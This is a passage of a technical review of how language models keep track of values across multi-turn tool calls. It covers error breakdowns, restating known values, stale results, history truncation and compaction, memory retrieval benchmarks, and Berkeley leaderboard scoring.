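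Sinha and colleagues tested the stronger kind of compounding directly. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, named a word at each turn and asked for the running total. They then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. With a fully correct history, the largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. GPT-5 is also a reasoning model, so the effect probably does not explain its shortfall in FuncBenchGen.

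A long run of wrong calls may come from few mistakes. Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, gave models chains of simple sums and restricted which earlier results they could see. One run of 64 steps contained 45 errors. Nineteen occurred at steps where a needed number was missing, and in the other 26 the model added correctly but started from a number that was already wrong.

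### Irrelevant functions that fit

Suppose that the list in the small task also contains `func_pib`, which takes beo/dej and returns ral/sot. It accepts 412, and its output differs from the second input of `func_tuv` only in subtype. Maekawa and colleagues call such a function *connected*, and connected functions hurt the performance of most models the most. Disconnected functions, which can't accept any value from the real chain, lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-5 did slightly better with them than with no irrelevant functions. This pattern resembles the experiments with competing values, in which old values of the right variable hurt performance far more than unrelated text did.

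Ignoring these irrelevant functions seems to take reasoning. When Maekawa and colleagues set GPT-5's reasoning to the minimum, it still solved more than half of the five-function tasks without irrelevant functions, but less than 20% of those with them.

Long chains are hard even when the list contains no irrelevant functions. In that setting, GPT-5 solved 80.0% of the tasks with 5 functions, 28.9% with 10 and 14.0% with 20. The last two figures are no better than its overall averages, though they come from only 45 and 50 tasks.

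### Four kinds of error

For each call, Maekawa and colleagues' software checked, in order, whether the function exists, whether the call has the right number of inputs, whether the model already has a value for each input, and whether that value is right. The table shows the percentage of wrong calls that failed at each check.

| Model | No such function | Wrong number of inputs | Value not yet known | Incorrect value | Wrong calls |
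|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 79.6 | 20.4 | 6,054 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.8 | 33.2 | 13,180 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.4 | 0.2 | 69.1 | 28.3 | 5,756 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0 | 0.9 | 81.3 | 17.9 | 235 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 74.0 | 25.8 | 9,472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.2 | 26.8 | 3,597 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.8 | 33.2 | 8,560 |

The models nearly always wrote well-formed calls to real functions. Between 67% and 81% of the wrong calls used a value the model had not yet obtained, like `func_tuv(412, 958)` above, and 18% to 33% used the wrong number for a value it had already obtained.

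The shares count calls rather than tasks, so a run with a dozen wrong calls counts a dozen times. GPT-5 made about eight wrong calls for every task it failed. The shares also don't show which error came first. If a value counts as known only once a tool has returned the right number, a single incorrect value early on would put many later calls in the "not yet known" column.

### Recall or planning

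When a model uses the wrong number for a value it already has, it has failed to recall the right one, or at least to select it. In a clear example from one of GPT-5's failed runs, the model called `func_hoj` correctly in its fifth call and got the number it needed. It then ran an irrelevant function, `func_pbb`, in its seventh call, and in its ninth it used the number from `func_pbb` instead of the one from `func_hoj`. As with San José and Lisbon, the right value was four calls back and a wrong one was two calls back.

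Calling a function too early looks more like bad planning. In another failed run, GPT-5 never called two of the required functions and called the target function twice with irrelevant values. Better memory wouldn't have helped, because the history didn't contain the right numbers. Some early calls may also happen because FuncBenchGen lets a model send several calls at once. A model that sends `func_ayj` and `func_kos` together has to make up the input of the second.

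The two overlap, because a model has to keep track of the values it already has to know which are still missing. Maekawa and colleagues interpret the premature calls partly as failures to do this. Sometimes a model plans correctly but makes a call that doesn't follow the plan. *StateAlign* (2026) describes a model that decided at the end of its reasoning to ask for the user's phone number, then called the tool with an invented one.

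If planning is the main problem, models should do much better when they already have the plan, and the evidence supports this. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, which turns a text into a fixed-length code, through 196 dependent tool calls. The instructions specified every step, but the model had to carry four large numbers from each round to the next, along with 16 more from the first call. On one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct. Another 71 runs produced none, though some were development runs cut short.

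Even if all 71 count as failures, the success rate is 20%, which implies that the model got more than 99% of its calls right. GPT-5's 14.0% on 20 functions without distractors implies that it got only about 91% of its calls right. The weaker model was therefore far more reliable per call when it didn't have to work out which call came next, although the tasks also differ in other ways, such as MD5 repeating the same three calls 64 times. Sinha and colleagues found something similar with their running totals, which involved no tool calls. When they named all the words in one message, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy.

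Recall errors were still the most common failure in the MD5 runs. The four numbers change places at the end of each round, and the most common new mistake was putting one in the wrong place. Some runs also skipped calls. Seven long runs went straight from round 39 to round 48, and none succeeded.

### Restating the known values

Maekawa and colleagues tried a simple remedy. Instead of returning only its own output, each function also returned a list of every value the model had obtained so far. In the small task, the third call would return something like this:

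```
ral/min = 267
Known values: mfmjsy = 731, beo/dej = 412, wdc/uqq = 958, ral/min = 267
```

With 5 required functions and only connected distractors, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. Most of the other models improved too, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse. Flash's result is unsurprising because it stops early, after one call, and so has almost nothing to restate. The pattern was similar for tasks with 10 functions.

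The list only repeats numbers already in the conversation, including wrong ones that came from wrong calls. With it, though, the model no longer has to search for the values or match each one to the function that produced it. The list also makes missing values easier to notice. After the second call it would contain no ral/min value, which might stop a model from calling `func_tuv` too soon. This probably explains why the remedy helped GPT-5 so much even though only a fifth of its wrong calls used an incorrect value.

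GPT-5's failures fell by half, from 30 of 80 tasks to 15, when the known values were in plain view. With samples this small, the true gain could be between about 5 and 32 percentage points. In Laban and Hayashi's experiment, repeating the user's own facts at the end of a conversation closed a similar share of the gap.

Restating three-digit numbers costs almost nothing, but real tool results can be long. If every result repeats all the earlier ones, a chain of $n$ calls puts

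$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

results into the history. For 20 calls this is 210 instead of 20. If each result were 4,000 tokens long, the history would grow from 80,000 tokens to 840,000, which would bring back all the problems of long inputs. Keeping only the latest list avoids most of this growth. Restating only the fields that later calls might need saves even more, but then someone has to decide in advance which fields those are.

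### Later work on similar aids

Anand and colleagues came closest to repeating the experiment. They built tasks of eight operations in which each result either repeats all the current values or leaves the model to work them out from the history. Most of their runs used simple programs rather than language models, to check that the test works. A very small language model completed none of 256 tasks, and another model completed 8 of 16. The design is promising, but these results are too limited to show yet whether restating the values helps the models of 2026.

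Other systems keep a similar list outside the conversation. *LedgerAgent* (2026) records tool results in a ledger, reinserts it at every turn, and blocks any call that conflicts with it or breaks a rule. In *From State to Action* (2026), the model learns to write down its evidence and check whether it is ready to act before making a call.

An elaborate record may be no better than a plain recap. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) compared a full state-tracking system with recaps that used as many model calls and tokens, and found no clear difference in 125 cases. A perfectly accurate record did better than the full system, so the accuracy of the record seems to matter more than its format.

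A model given a perfect list still needs to reason about it. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested whether two small models could avoid commands that the current state ruled out. Letting them reason first cut the rate of forbidden commands from 49% to 6% for Qwen3-8B and from 40% to 4% for Qwen3.5-9B. Placing a correct table of the state right before the command didn't have the same effect. In the MD5 runs, too, returning the model's own earlier reasoning to it at every step helped most. Without this, the runs usually collapsed within 24 calls, and copying the same words into the visible replies didn't help.

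Sometimes a tool can return conclusions that the model would otherwise have to work out. In a test from *AT-AT* (2026), a customer claimed to have booked a flight 10 hours earlier and demanded a refund. When the lookup tool returned only the booking date, the model accepted the claim. When the tool also returned the hours since booking (321) and a flag showing that the 24-hour limit had passed, the model refused. The model's instructions included the current time in both cases, so it could have worked out the extra information itself.

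### Pointing to a value instead of copying it

A model can avoid copying altogether if it can refer to a result by name. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) lets a later call point to an earlier one, and the software fills in the value. With `$1` for the result of the first call, the small task becomes

```
func_yep(731)
func_ayj("$1")
func_kos("$2")
func_tuv("$1", "$3")
```

and the model can send all four calls at once. *TaReD* (2026) likewise stores values under fixed references, so that later calls can retrieve them without full copies of earlier results in the context. *I-PTC* (2026) has the model write Python code and keeps its variables alive between rounds.

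Passing a reference such as `$2` instead of the value prevents slips in copying long identifiers and uses far fewer tokens than restating results. It also makes some premature calls easier to catch, because the software can reject a reference to a result that doesn't exist but can't detect that 958 is the wrong number. A model can still choose the wrong references, as in `func_tuv("$2", "$3")`, just as it could choose the wrong numbers. Choosing correctly may be harder when the value itself isn't in view.

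### Results that go out of date

A tool result describes the world at the moment of the call. If the world changes afterwards, the result becomes stale, even if nobody in the conversation has mentioned the change. A model can cause this itself, for example by moving a hotel booking by a day, after which an earlier lookup in the conversation still shows the old dates.

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give the example of an online shop. A model reads a settings file in which orders of 100 or more ship free. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When the model is asked whether an order of 60 ships free, it answers no, because its history still contains the old figure. The mistake comes from copying that figure accurately, and a list of known values would repeat it after every call.

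In the test, three models each had to answer 40 questions from a set of files. As soon as a model had read a file containing a false fact, the software restored the true one. The table shows how many questions each model got right and how many tokens the three models used in total.

| | No help | Alert | Differences | Concord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
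| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |
| Tokens (millions) | 1.56 | 1.66 | 2.65 | 1.42 |

In the alert condition, the model received a note that the file had changed. Claude Sonnet 5 still got 14 questions wrong, although it could have read the file again. In the differences condition, the model had to look at the changes before answering, which worked better but used the most tokens. Liu and colleagues' system, Concord, records which file each result came from. When the file changes, Concord corrects the old text in the history if the edit is small, and otherwise removes the text and makes the model read the file again.

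All three models got every question right without the switch, so the errors in the first column come from the outdated results. But the test made a change happen at the worst possible moment in every task, so it doesn't show how often these errors occur in practice. Correcting the history also requires a way to detect the change, which is easy for a local file and much harder for a hotel's prices. Where the change can't be detected, it is safest to look the value up again just before any call in which an error would do serious harm.

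Old calls, like old results, can mislead a model. *When History Lies* (2026) describes a history in which a failed call used the argument name `paymentId`, which a model may copy even though the tool requires `payment_id`. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), some commands stopped working partway through a task. Claude Sonnet 5 still used outdated commands 2.33 times per task, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.93 times. A stored memory cut Gemini's figure to 0.44 but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2.38 to 2.76, perhaps because the memory preserved the old commands.

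## When the earlier turn is no longer in the prompt

In most of the experiments so far, the needed value was in the model's input. But a conversation may outgrow the context window, and developers often shorten long ones anyway to save money. They can cut the oldest turns, clear old tool results, replace old turns with a summary, or store facts elsewhere and fetch them when needed. Even a method that keeps the gist of the conversation can lose an exact value that a later call requires.

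Suppose that a user asks for a hotel in Lisbon from 14 to 17 May, and the booking tool returns

```json
{"booking_id": "HB-70918-KQ2", "status": "confirmed", "free_cancellation_until": "2027-05-10"}
```

Sixty turns later, the user writes, "Please cancel my hotel in Lisbon." The correct call is `cancel_booking(booking_id="HB-70918-KQ2")`. The user typed the city and the dates, but the booking number came from the tool. Whether that number is still in the prompt depends on how the developer shortened the history.

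### Cutting the oldest turns

OpenAI's *Module*, a reference page for its Ruby library, describes two settings for input that exceeds the context window. By default, the request fails with an error. With the setting `auto`, the software drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. In OpenAI's *Class Response.Truncation*, an older page for its Java library, the same setting drops items from the middle, so whether an opening message is kept may depend on the version. According to *Class RealtimeTruncation*, OpenAI's interface for live conversations also drops the oldest messages first. A model with a 32,000-token window that reserves 4,096 tokens for output can hold 28,224 tokens of conversation before messages are dropped.

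Cutting from the beginning removes the booking number along with the request and the model's reply. The remaining text may contain no sign that the number ever existed. The model can still recover it by using a tool that lists the user's bookings, if it has one, or by asking the user. Otherwise it may invent a number, as models often did in *ToolHaystack* when a value was missing. The default error is less convenient, but it alerts the developer that something must be removed from the prompt.

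### Clearing old tool results

A less drastic method keeps the conversation and removes only the bulky tool results. By default, Anthropic's *Context editing* waits until the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, then replaces the oldest results with placeholder text and keeps the three most recent. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, uses the same defaults in its *ClearToolUsesEdit*.

The model's own calls stay in the history unless the developer chooses to clear them too. In the example, the model would see something like this:

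```
call:    book_hotel(city="Lisbon", start="2027-05-14", end="2027-05-17")
result:  [old tool result cleared]
```

The city and dates still appear in two places, the user's message and the call. The booking number remains only if the model repeated it in its reply to the user. The placeholder shows that there was a result, so the model could run the tool again to get it back. That works for a weather lookup, but running `book_hotel` again would book a second room.

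Anthropic gives file contents and search results as examples of text that a model no longer needs after processing it, but an identifier is mainly used later. Developers can exempt particular tools from clearing, which would be sensible for `book_hotel`. They can also give the model a memory tool for writing notes to files. As the prompt approaches the clearing threshold, the model automatically gets a warning to save important information. *Compaction*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a similar warning in Inspect, the institute's software for testing models. A warning helps only if the model recognises, perhaps fifty turns in advance, that the user may want to cancel the booking.

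Anthropic clears results on its own servers, so the developer still has the full history, including the number. Code can find the number there and put it into the call, even when it is no longer in the prompt.

### Replacing old turns with a summary

Developers call the use of summaries *compaction*. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes how the model writes a summary that replaces the older turns, while the latest turns can stay word for word. Anthropic also documents a version that runs in the developer's own software, with an example that shrinks a history of nearly 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 3,000.

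A summary of the hotel booking might read, "The user has a hotel in Lisbon from 14 to 17 May and can cancel free of charge until 10 May." This is accurate but omits the booking number needed for the cancellation call. The default instructions for that version cover the task, the current state, discoveries, next steps and the user's preferences. They mention file paths but not identifiers such as booking numbers. Anthropic lists tasks that need "precise recall of early conversation details" among the less suitable uses, and it advises developers to write their own instructions if the default summary omits something needed in a later turn. openskynet's *Compaction*, a copy of the documentation for the AI agent OpenClaw, describes summaries that preserve such identifiers by default.

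In OpenAI's *Compact conversation*, a request to compact a history returns all the user's messages, followed by a single encrypted item that stands for the rest. The city and dates the user gave are therefore kept exactly, while the booking number the tool returned depends on the encrypted item. OpenAI describes this item as opaque, so a developer can check for the number only by continuing the conversation and seeing whether the model gets the call right. With automatic compaction, developers may also drop everything before the latest encrypted item, including the user's messages.

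A long conversation may go through several summaries, each made partly from the last. Later summaries can't restore a detail that an earlier one left out, so the risk of loss grows with each summary. If each summary has a 98% chance of keeping the booking number, the number has an 82% chance of surviving ten summaries. Keeping identifiers in a separate list that the summariser never rewrites avoids this problem.

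### Condensing short conversations

Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *MT-OSC*, tested a summarising method on function calls. After four exchanges between user and model, a second model condenses them in the background into one short exchange. It then condenses that short exchange together with the next three, and so on. Hand-written examples show this second model when to keep the user's exact words and when to drop an irrelevant turn.

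Singh and colleagues compared condensing the history with keeping all of it and with keeping only the last four exchanges. Only one of their ten datasets involves function calls. It contains Berkeley leaderboard requests that Laban and Hayashi had split into short messages. The scores are the percentage of conversations that succeeded.

| Model | Full history | Last four exchanges | Condensed |
|---|---|---|---|
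| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.8 | 86.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 69.2 |

The test had only about 53 conversations, so Llama's gain from condensing amounts to about three conversations. GPT-4.1 lost about five conversations when the software dropped the oldest exchanges, which fits a task where any message may contain an argument for the tool call. In a larger comparison, condensing also raised the average score of 13 models from 67% to 74% in conversations of at least six turns. Twelve of the models improved, including GPT-5 (from 64% to 73%), and one stayed the same.

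Condensing the history likely helps by removing some of the model's early guesses. Li and colleagues got a similar benefit by replacing the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". Saving space can't explain much of the gain, because the full histories in this dataset averaged only 165 tokens and the condensed ones 124.

Condensing can also make a guess look more certain. In one maths conversation, the user says that Elvis drives west for five hours but gives no speed. The model assumes 60 miles an hour and calculates 300 miles. An ordinary summary put the 300 miles into the user's side of the conversation. The MT-OSC version left it out of the user's side, but its record of the model's reply still contained "After driving 300 miles west", without the assumed speed. A later tool call that needed a distance could easily use that figure.

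Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets don't explore tool use. The function-calling conversations contain user messages and attempted calls, not long tool results, so they can't be used to test whether condensing preserves a detail such as a booking number. Scoring was also lenient, since a conversation counted as a success if the model got the call right at any turn.

One of their other datasets tests recall of details from early turns more directly, though through answering questions rather than calling tools. The user supplies a document in the first turn and asks about it in the following turns. All 13 models got lower ratings with condensed histories, and the average fell from 8.7 to 8.0 out of 10. Losses on other datasets were kept small by a safeguard that skips condensing when the user has supplied a lot of text and the model's replies keep returning to the same content.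 Without this safeguard, the score for describing tables fell from 0.18 to 0.09.

### Storing facts and fetching them

External memory keeps old text in a database and puts only a small part of it into each prompt. Usually, a program converts each stored passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In a step called *retrieval*, it converts the new request the same way, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings, and gives them to the model. Systems that store the original turns keep the booking number intact, but systems that store notes or facts extracted by a model may have already lost it.

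In either case, the program has to find the right passage. "Please cancel my hotel in Lisbon" should match the user's original request quite well. It may not match the tool result, which contains a code, a status and a date but not the word "Lisbon". If the program stores the request and the result separately, it could retrieve the request without the code. "Cancel it" would hardly match the request or the result.

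### Mem2ActBench

In *Mem2ActBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory systems can supply the arguments of tool calls. They note that the memory tasks in version 4 of the Berkeley leaderboard typically cover shorter interactions. They built 2,029 sessions of about 13 turns each from two collections of tool-use examples and one of ordinary chats. A language model extracted facts about the user, put them in order and removed contradictions.

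Shen and colleagues then constructed a complete tool call with values from the stored facts, and had a model write a request that left those values out. For example, "Find a flight that fits the budget I mentioned earlier" is acceptable if an earlier turn gives the budget as $500. They rejected "Help me book a flight to Seattle" because it contains the city, and "Find me a place that serves pasta and pizza" because it reveals that the cuisine is Italian. Finally, another model tried to write the call using only the request and the tool's documentation. The final set of 400 tasks includes only requests on which this model failed.

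Human experts checked 200 of the tasks and judged that 91.3% required memory, so the filter missed some that could be guessed without it. They also checked 150 sequences of facts from the histories and found only 86.7% coherent. The facts come from unrelated source conversations, and one supposed user likes fish, is a vegetarian who enjoys croissants and wine, and requires vegan lunches. Some reference answers may therefore depend on a questionable account of what the user currently wants.

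The main experiment used seven memory systems with three sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from 2024. The model received the correct tool, so it only had to fill in the arguments. The scores are argument F1 (F1 over the arguments of each call), out of 100.

| Memory system | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 31.0 | 33.7 | 35.9 |
| Plain retrieval | 26.7 | 33.9 | 35.3 |
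| MemTree | 24.6 | 31.9 | 33.2 |
| Mem0 | 14.2 | 24.5 | 29.0 |
| LangMem | 17.1 | 18.7 | 24.0 |
| SCM | 15.0 | 17.4 | 22.7 |
| Generative Agents | 14.4 | 17.8 | 22.4 |

With the largest model, the best system was A-Mem, which organises memories as linked notes, but plain retrieval scored less than a point lower. Organising memories this way mattered more for the smallest model. Larger models scored higher with every system, although going from 32 to 72 billion parameters added only 3.5 points on average.

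These scores are low even though the experiment used only the 429 sessions that contained the necessary evidence. Leaving out the other 1,600 presumably made the search easier. Shen and colleagues also report a "tool accuracy" of 87–97%. They define this as getting the tool and every argument exactly right, but the figure probably measures how often the model called the right tool. It can't fit their definition, because in a later test with only the correct tool available, just 18.25% of the calls (73 of 400) were entirely right.

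### Finding the evidence and using it

Shen and colleagues varied which memories the model received, to separate retrieval from the rest of the task. With no memories, the model scored 10.0. With the best ordinary search, which combined keywords with embeddings and fetched five items, it scored 30.7. Fetching ten items gave 30.3. When the researchers supplied exactly the right memories, the score rose to 53.8.

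They conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. Perfect retrieval would raise the best ordinary search score by 23 points, to 53.8, but better retrieval can't recover the 46 points still missing from a perfect score. By this measure, retrieval accounts for only a third of the shortfall.

Some of the remaining errors involve arguments that never appear in the history and should take the default value from the tool's schema, so recall isn't the problem. Models did worst on these arguments, often inventing a plausible value or taking one from an irrelevant part of the history. The largest model handled values that needed some interpretation, such as turning "upcoming week" into `days=7`, nearly as well as values the user had stated directly.

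Shen and colleagues found that models had far more trouble with long or specialised values, such as web addresses, other complicated identifiers and nested data, than with short strings and numbers. The models sometimes cut these values short or changed individual characters. A system may therefore retrieve the right passage and still produce `HB-70918-KQ` instead of `HB-70918-KQ2`. Passing a reference to the stored value instead of copying it would avoid this.

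The error breakdown fits both sides of the argument. Missing evidence was the most common cause of failure, even for the strongest systems. But as the systems improved, a growing share of failures involved evidence that the system had retrieved and the model had not used. Some of the calls counted as retrieval failures might also have failed with the evidence in the prompt, so that count may hide later problems.

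Having to choose a tool made the task harder when the alternatives were similar to the right one. The model chose correctly 93.5% of the time when the other four tools were unrelated, but only 69.8% of the time when they were similar. Even when it chose correctly among similar tools, its argument F1 was 22.6, compared with 29.9 when the right tool was the only one.

### Evidence from the second quarter of the history

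Most of the systems did worst when the earliest piece of evidence came from the second quarter of the history. A-Mem's F1 fell from about 36 to about 25, while plain retrieval stayed above 30 in every quarter. Shen and colleagues compare the dip to models' neglect of the middle of a long prompt, but that explanation fits these systems poorly. A memory system gives the model a few selected passages, so a fact from the middle of the history isn't necessarily in the middle of the prompt.

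The dip may instead come from how each system stores or ranks old material, or from differences between the tasks. A task that needs several facts is counted in the quarter where the earliest one appears, so the quarters may differ in how many facts their tasks require. Shen and colleagues don't report how many tasks fell into each quarter. If the 400 tasks were evenly spread, each quarter's score would be based on about 100 tasks.

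The benchmark doesn't let a model search again after a bad result or ask the user, though a deployed assistant could do both. The experiments also cover only one model family, now two years old. Newer models may well make better use of the evidence, but they would still depend on the memory system to find it.

### Comparisons on answering questions

Broader comparisons of memory strategies help explain why retrieval fails, but they test models on answering questions rather than writing tool calls. *AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026) compared several strategies using Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows results for two sets of conversations, LoCoMo (19 to 28 sessions per conversation) and MSC (about five). "Found" is the share of relevant sessions among the first five items retrieved, and F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer.

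| Strategy | LoCoMo, found | LoCoMo, F1 | MSC, found | MSC, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent turns only | 0.000 | 0.045 | 0.644 | 0.186 |
| Summaries | 0.005 | 0.046 | 0.766 | 0.185 |
| Graph of people and things | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.519 | 0.172 |
| Retrieval by embedding | 0.573 | 0.112 | 0.864 | 0.177 |

On the long conversations, only retrieval by embedding found a useful amount of the evidence. Summaries scored near zero, perhaps partly because the measure counts only five items, while that strategy gives the model all its summaries. But the answers were no better than with recent turns alone, so the summaries evidently preserved little of the information needed to answer the questions.

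In the shorter conversations, retrieval with embeddings found the most evidence but led to slightly worse answers than using recent turns or summaries. This again suggests that finding the evidence is not enough to produce a good answer, at least for a small model. Answers can earn partial credit for sharing some words with the correct one, so recalling an exact booking number would be a harsher test.

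Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, suggest why a single detail is hard to find. Many systems represent a whole session with one embedding, so one useful turn gets lost among the others. Their method scores each turn separately and ranks the session by its best one:

$$S(c, u) = \max_j \, s(u, t_j)$$

Here $u$ is the request, $t_j$ is a turn in session $c$, and $s$ is the similarity between the request and the turn. Suppose a session has one turn about the Lisbon hotel with a similarity of 0.8 and 19 other turns at 0.2. Its average is only 0.23, so a session of vaguely related turns at 0.3 would rank higher. Ranking sessions by their most similar turn puts the Lisbon session first.

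On LoCoMo, this simple method found 69.4% of the relevant sessions in its top three, compared with 56.9% for the best of the other systems. Wu and colleagues also found that irrelevant sessions hurt the answers, since the model did better when given only the relevant sessions from the top three than when given all three. Having another model then extract only the passages relevant to the question raised F1 from 21.1 to 22.7.

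Such pruning, like summarising, can remove details that a later tool call needs. The extracting model may keep the sentence about the hotel but drop the `booking_id` that `cancel_booking` requires. Giving it the tool's schema as well as the user's request would make that mistake less likely.

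## What general benchmarks of multi-turn function calling show

The multi-turn scores that developers quote when they release a model mostly come from general benchmarks of function calling, the best known of which is the Berkeley leaderboard. Each gives a single score for choosing tools, carrying out several requests in order and sometimes recalling an earlier value. In a summary for general readers, Patil and colleagues write that top models do well on one-off questions but "still stumble when they must remember context". Scores on the leaderboard fall when the conversations contain more text, but few conversations seem to need a value from far back, and much of the fall could have other causes.

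### How the Berkeley leaderboard scores a conversation

The Gorilla project added multi-turn tests to its leaderboard in version 3, in September 2024. The tests consist of 800 conversations, 200 in each of four categories, all built on the same scenarios. In the *base* conversations, the model has everything it needs. In the *missing-function* conversations, a necessary tool is unavailable for one turn, and in the *missing-parameter* ones, one of the user's messages leaves out a necessary value. The *long-context* conversations include a lot of irrelevant data.

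The model works with simulated services, such as a file system, a trading account, a travel agency and a car. The user is a script that sends the same messages in the same order whatever the model does. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes the scoring, based on a reading of its code. After each turn, the software compares the model's services with copies on which it has run a reference solution. The visible state must match, and the model must have obtained every result that the reference calls returned. A conversation passes only if all its turns pass.

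These conversations are short. The base category has 734 user turns in 200 conversations, an average of fewer than four, and the reference solutions need fewer than six calls per conversation. A value from the first message is therefore usually no more than three turns back. Kovalenko and Redchych note that the users state every value in the request, so the model rarely has to look back even that far.

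A base conversation in a copy of the data on Hugging Face comes close to this pattern. The user asks the model to move `final_report.pdf` to a folder called `temp`, and in the next message to search "the file" for a budget analysis. The third message gives the file name again. Only "the file" depends on an earlier turn, and that dependency spans only one turn.

A pass doesn't show that the model remembered anything, because extra calls don't lower the score. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 459 lookups beyond the reference solutions in the 200 base conversations. Some of these were probably sensible exploration, but a model that has lost track of a value can also look it up again. Repeating a lookup is often the right thing to do in a real application, but it makes the score a poor measure of recall.

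A failure also doesn't show that the model forgot. For example, the software doesn't check which folder the model is in, so a model that moves into the wrong folder can pass that turn and fail a later one when it writes a file there. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes a conversation that failed because the model reported a tyre pressure as "32.0 PSI" and the answer key had "32 PSI".

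### Where the long-context category puts the extra text

The long-context category doesn't seem to put more turns between a fact and the call that needs it, so it is probably not a good test of distance. According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, a documentation page for a testing toolkit, the user's messages average 803.33 characters per conversation in the base category and 803.29 in the long-context one. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes the added material as hundreds of files or thousands of records. The extra text is therefore in the simulated services, and the model sees it only when a tool returns it, such as when the model lists a crowded folder.

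The distance in turns stays the same, but the distance in tokens depends on what the model looks at and when, and one score combines three cases. If the model never lists the crowded folder, the conversation may be almost the same as in the base category. If it lists the folder between the source turn and the target call, the distance grows by the length of the listing. If the value it needs is inside the listing, the difficulty is finding one item in a long result, as in the hotel and car search questions that Kate and colleagues used in an experiment separate from their test of distance.

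The conversations also aren't very long by current standards. When Liu and Han ran gemma-4-31B-it with a 32,000-token window, 38 of the 200 long-context conversations exceeded it, so most of the category falls in the lower half of the range that *LongFuncEval* covered.

*UniACE* (2026) scores these conversations in a way that is closer to a test of recall. A language model judges whether the agent correctly used details from earlier rounds, with exact file names and identifiers. But the judge is instructed to accept rereading a file for confirmation, so an agent can pass without remembering the file's contents.

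### Base and long-context scores

The table compares the two categories for each model. The scores for GPT-4o and o1, and the first entry for Hammer2.1-7B, are from early 2025. Those for Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-32B are from the *AgenticQwen* paper (2026), and the one for DeepSeek-V3 is from *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026). Kovalenko and Redchych measured the rest. The last column shows the loss as a share of the base score.

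| Model | Base | Long context | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 58.0 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5 | 66.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.5 | 54.0 | 8% |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0 | 67.0 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.0 | 34.5 | 16% |
| o1 | 40.5 | 33.0 | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0 | 46.5 | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.5 | 33.0 | 35% |
| xLAM-2-3B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 | 31.5 | 39% |
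| Hammer2.1-7B (2026) | 24.0 | 13.0 | 46% |
| Hammer2.1-7B (2025) | 35.5 | 14.0 | 61% |

Every model did worse with the extra data, and the smaller ones mostly lost more. Within the Qwen3 family, the loss grew from 8% to 35% to 39% as the models shrank. Small models aren't necessarily worse at keeping track of a value among irrelevant text, though, since Llama-xLAM-2-8B lost only 13%, about a third as much as Qwen3-8B, which is the same size.

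The size of the context window may explain part of this. Kovalenko and Redchych gave each open model a window of 65,536 tokens, or the model's maximum if that was smaller. They counted a conversation as a failure if it outgrew the window, which happened in between 1 and 62 of the 200 long-context conversations, depending on the model. They don't say which model had 62. If it was Qwen3-8B, and the lost conversations were a random sample, these failures alone would have lowered its score from 52 to about 36, which is most of the drop to its actual score of 31.5. Running out of context is a different limitation from failing to use a value that is in the prompt.

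For the strongest models the loss is so small that errors in the benchmark could account for a good part of it. Liu and Han found 31 conversations with faulty or disputed answer keys or flawed tasks. In one, the user wants a tweet with the names of the files in a folder, which has two, and the answer key adds a dozen image files that no listing could return. Twelve of the 31 are in the long-context category and only five are in the base category. The difference of seven conversations is worth 3.5 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 lost 5.5 points between the two categories, so faulty answers could be responsible for more than half of that. (Liu and Han found most of the 31 by looking at conversations that every strong model had failed, so it's reasonable to suppose that Sonnet failed them too.)

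The scores are also noisy. Hammer2.1-7B scored 35.5 on the base category in one source and 24.0 in another, so comparing models using scores from different sources is risky. Kovalenko and Redchych found that between 22 and 147 of the 800 conversations switched between pass and fail across two runs of the same open model, even when nothing relevant had changed. A difference of four or five points on 200 conversations is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but a loss of 20 points or more is clearly real, whatever its cause.

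Another odd result is that Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small model trained for tool calls, beat Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all four categories. Kovalenko and Redchych rescored the same runs, failing any conversation in which the model made an unrequested destructive call, such as deleting a file or paying for something, or repeated a call that should happen only once. Sonnet then led the base category by 69.0 to 62.5. Kwak and colleagues had already found in *ToolHaystack* that models fine-tuned for tools can do well in short conversations and badly in longer ones, so a high rank on this leaderboard is weak evidence of good recall.

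### When a tool or a value is missing
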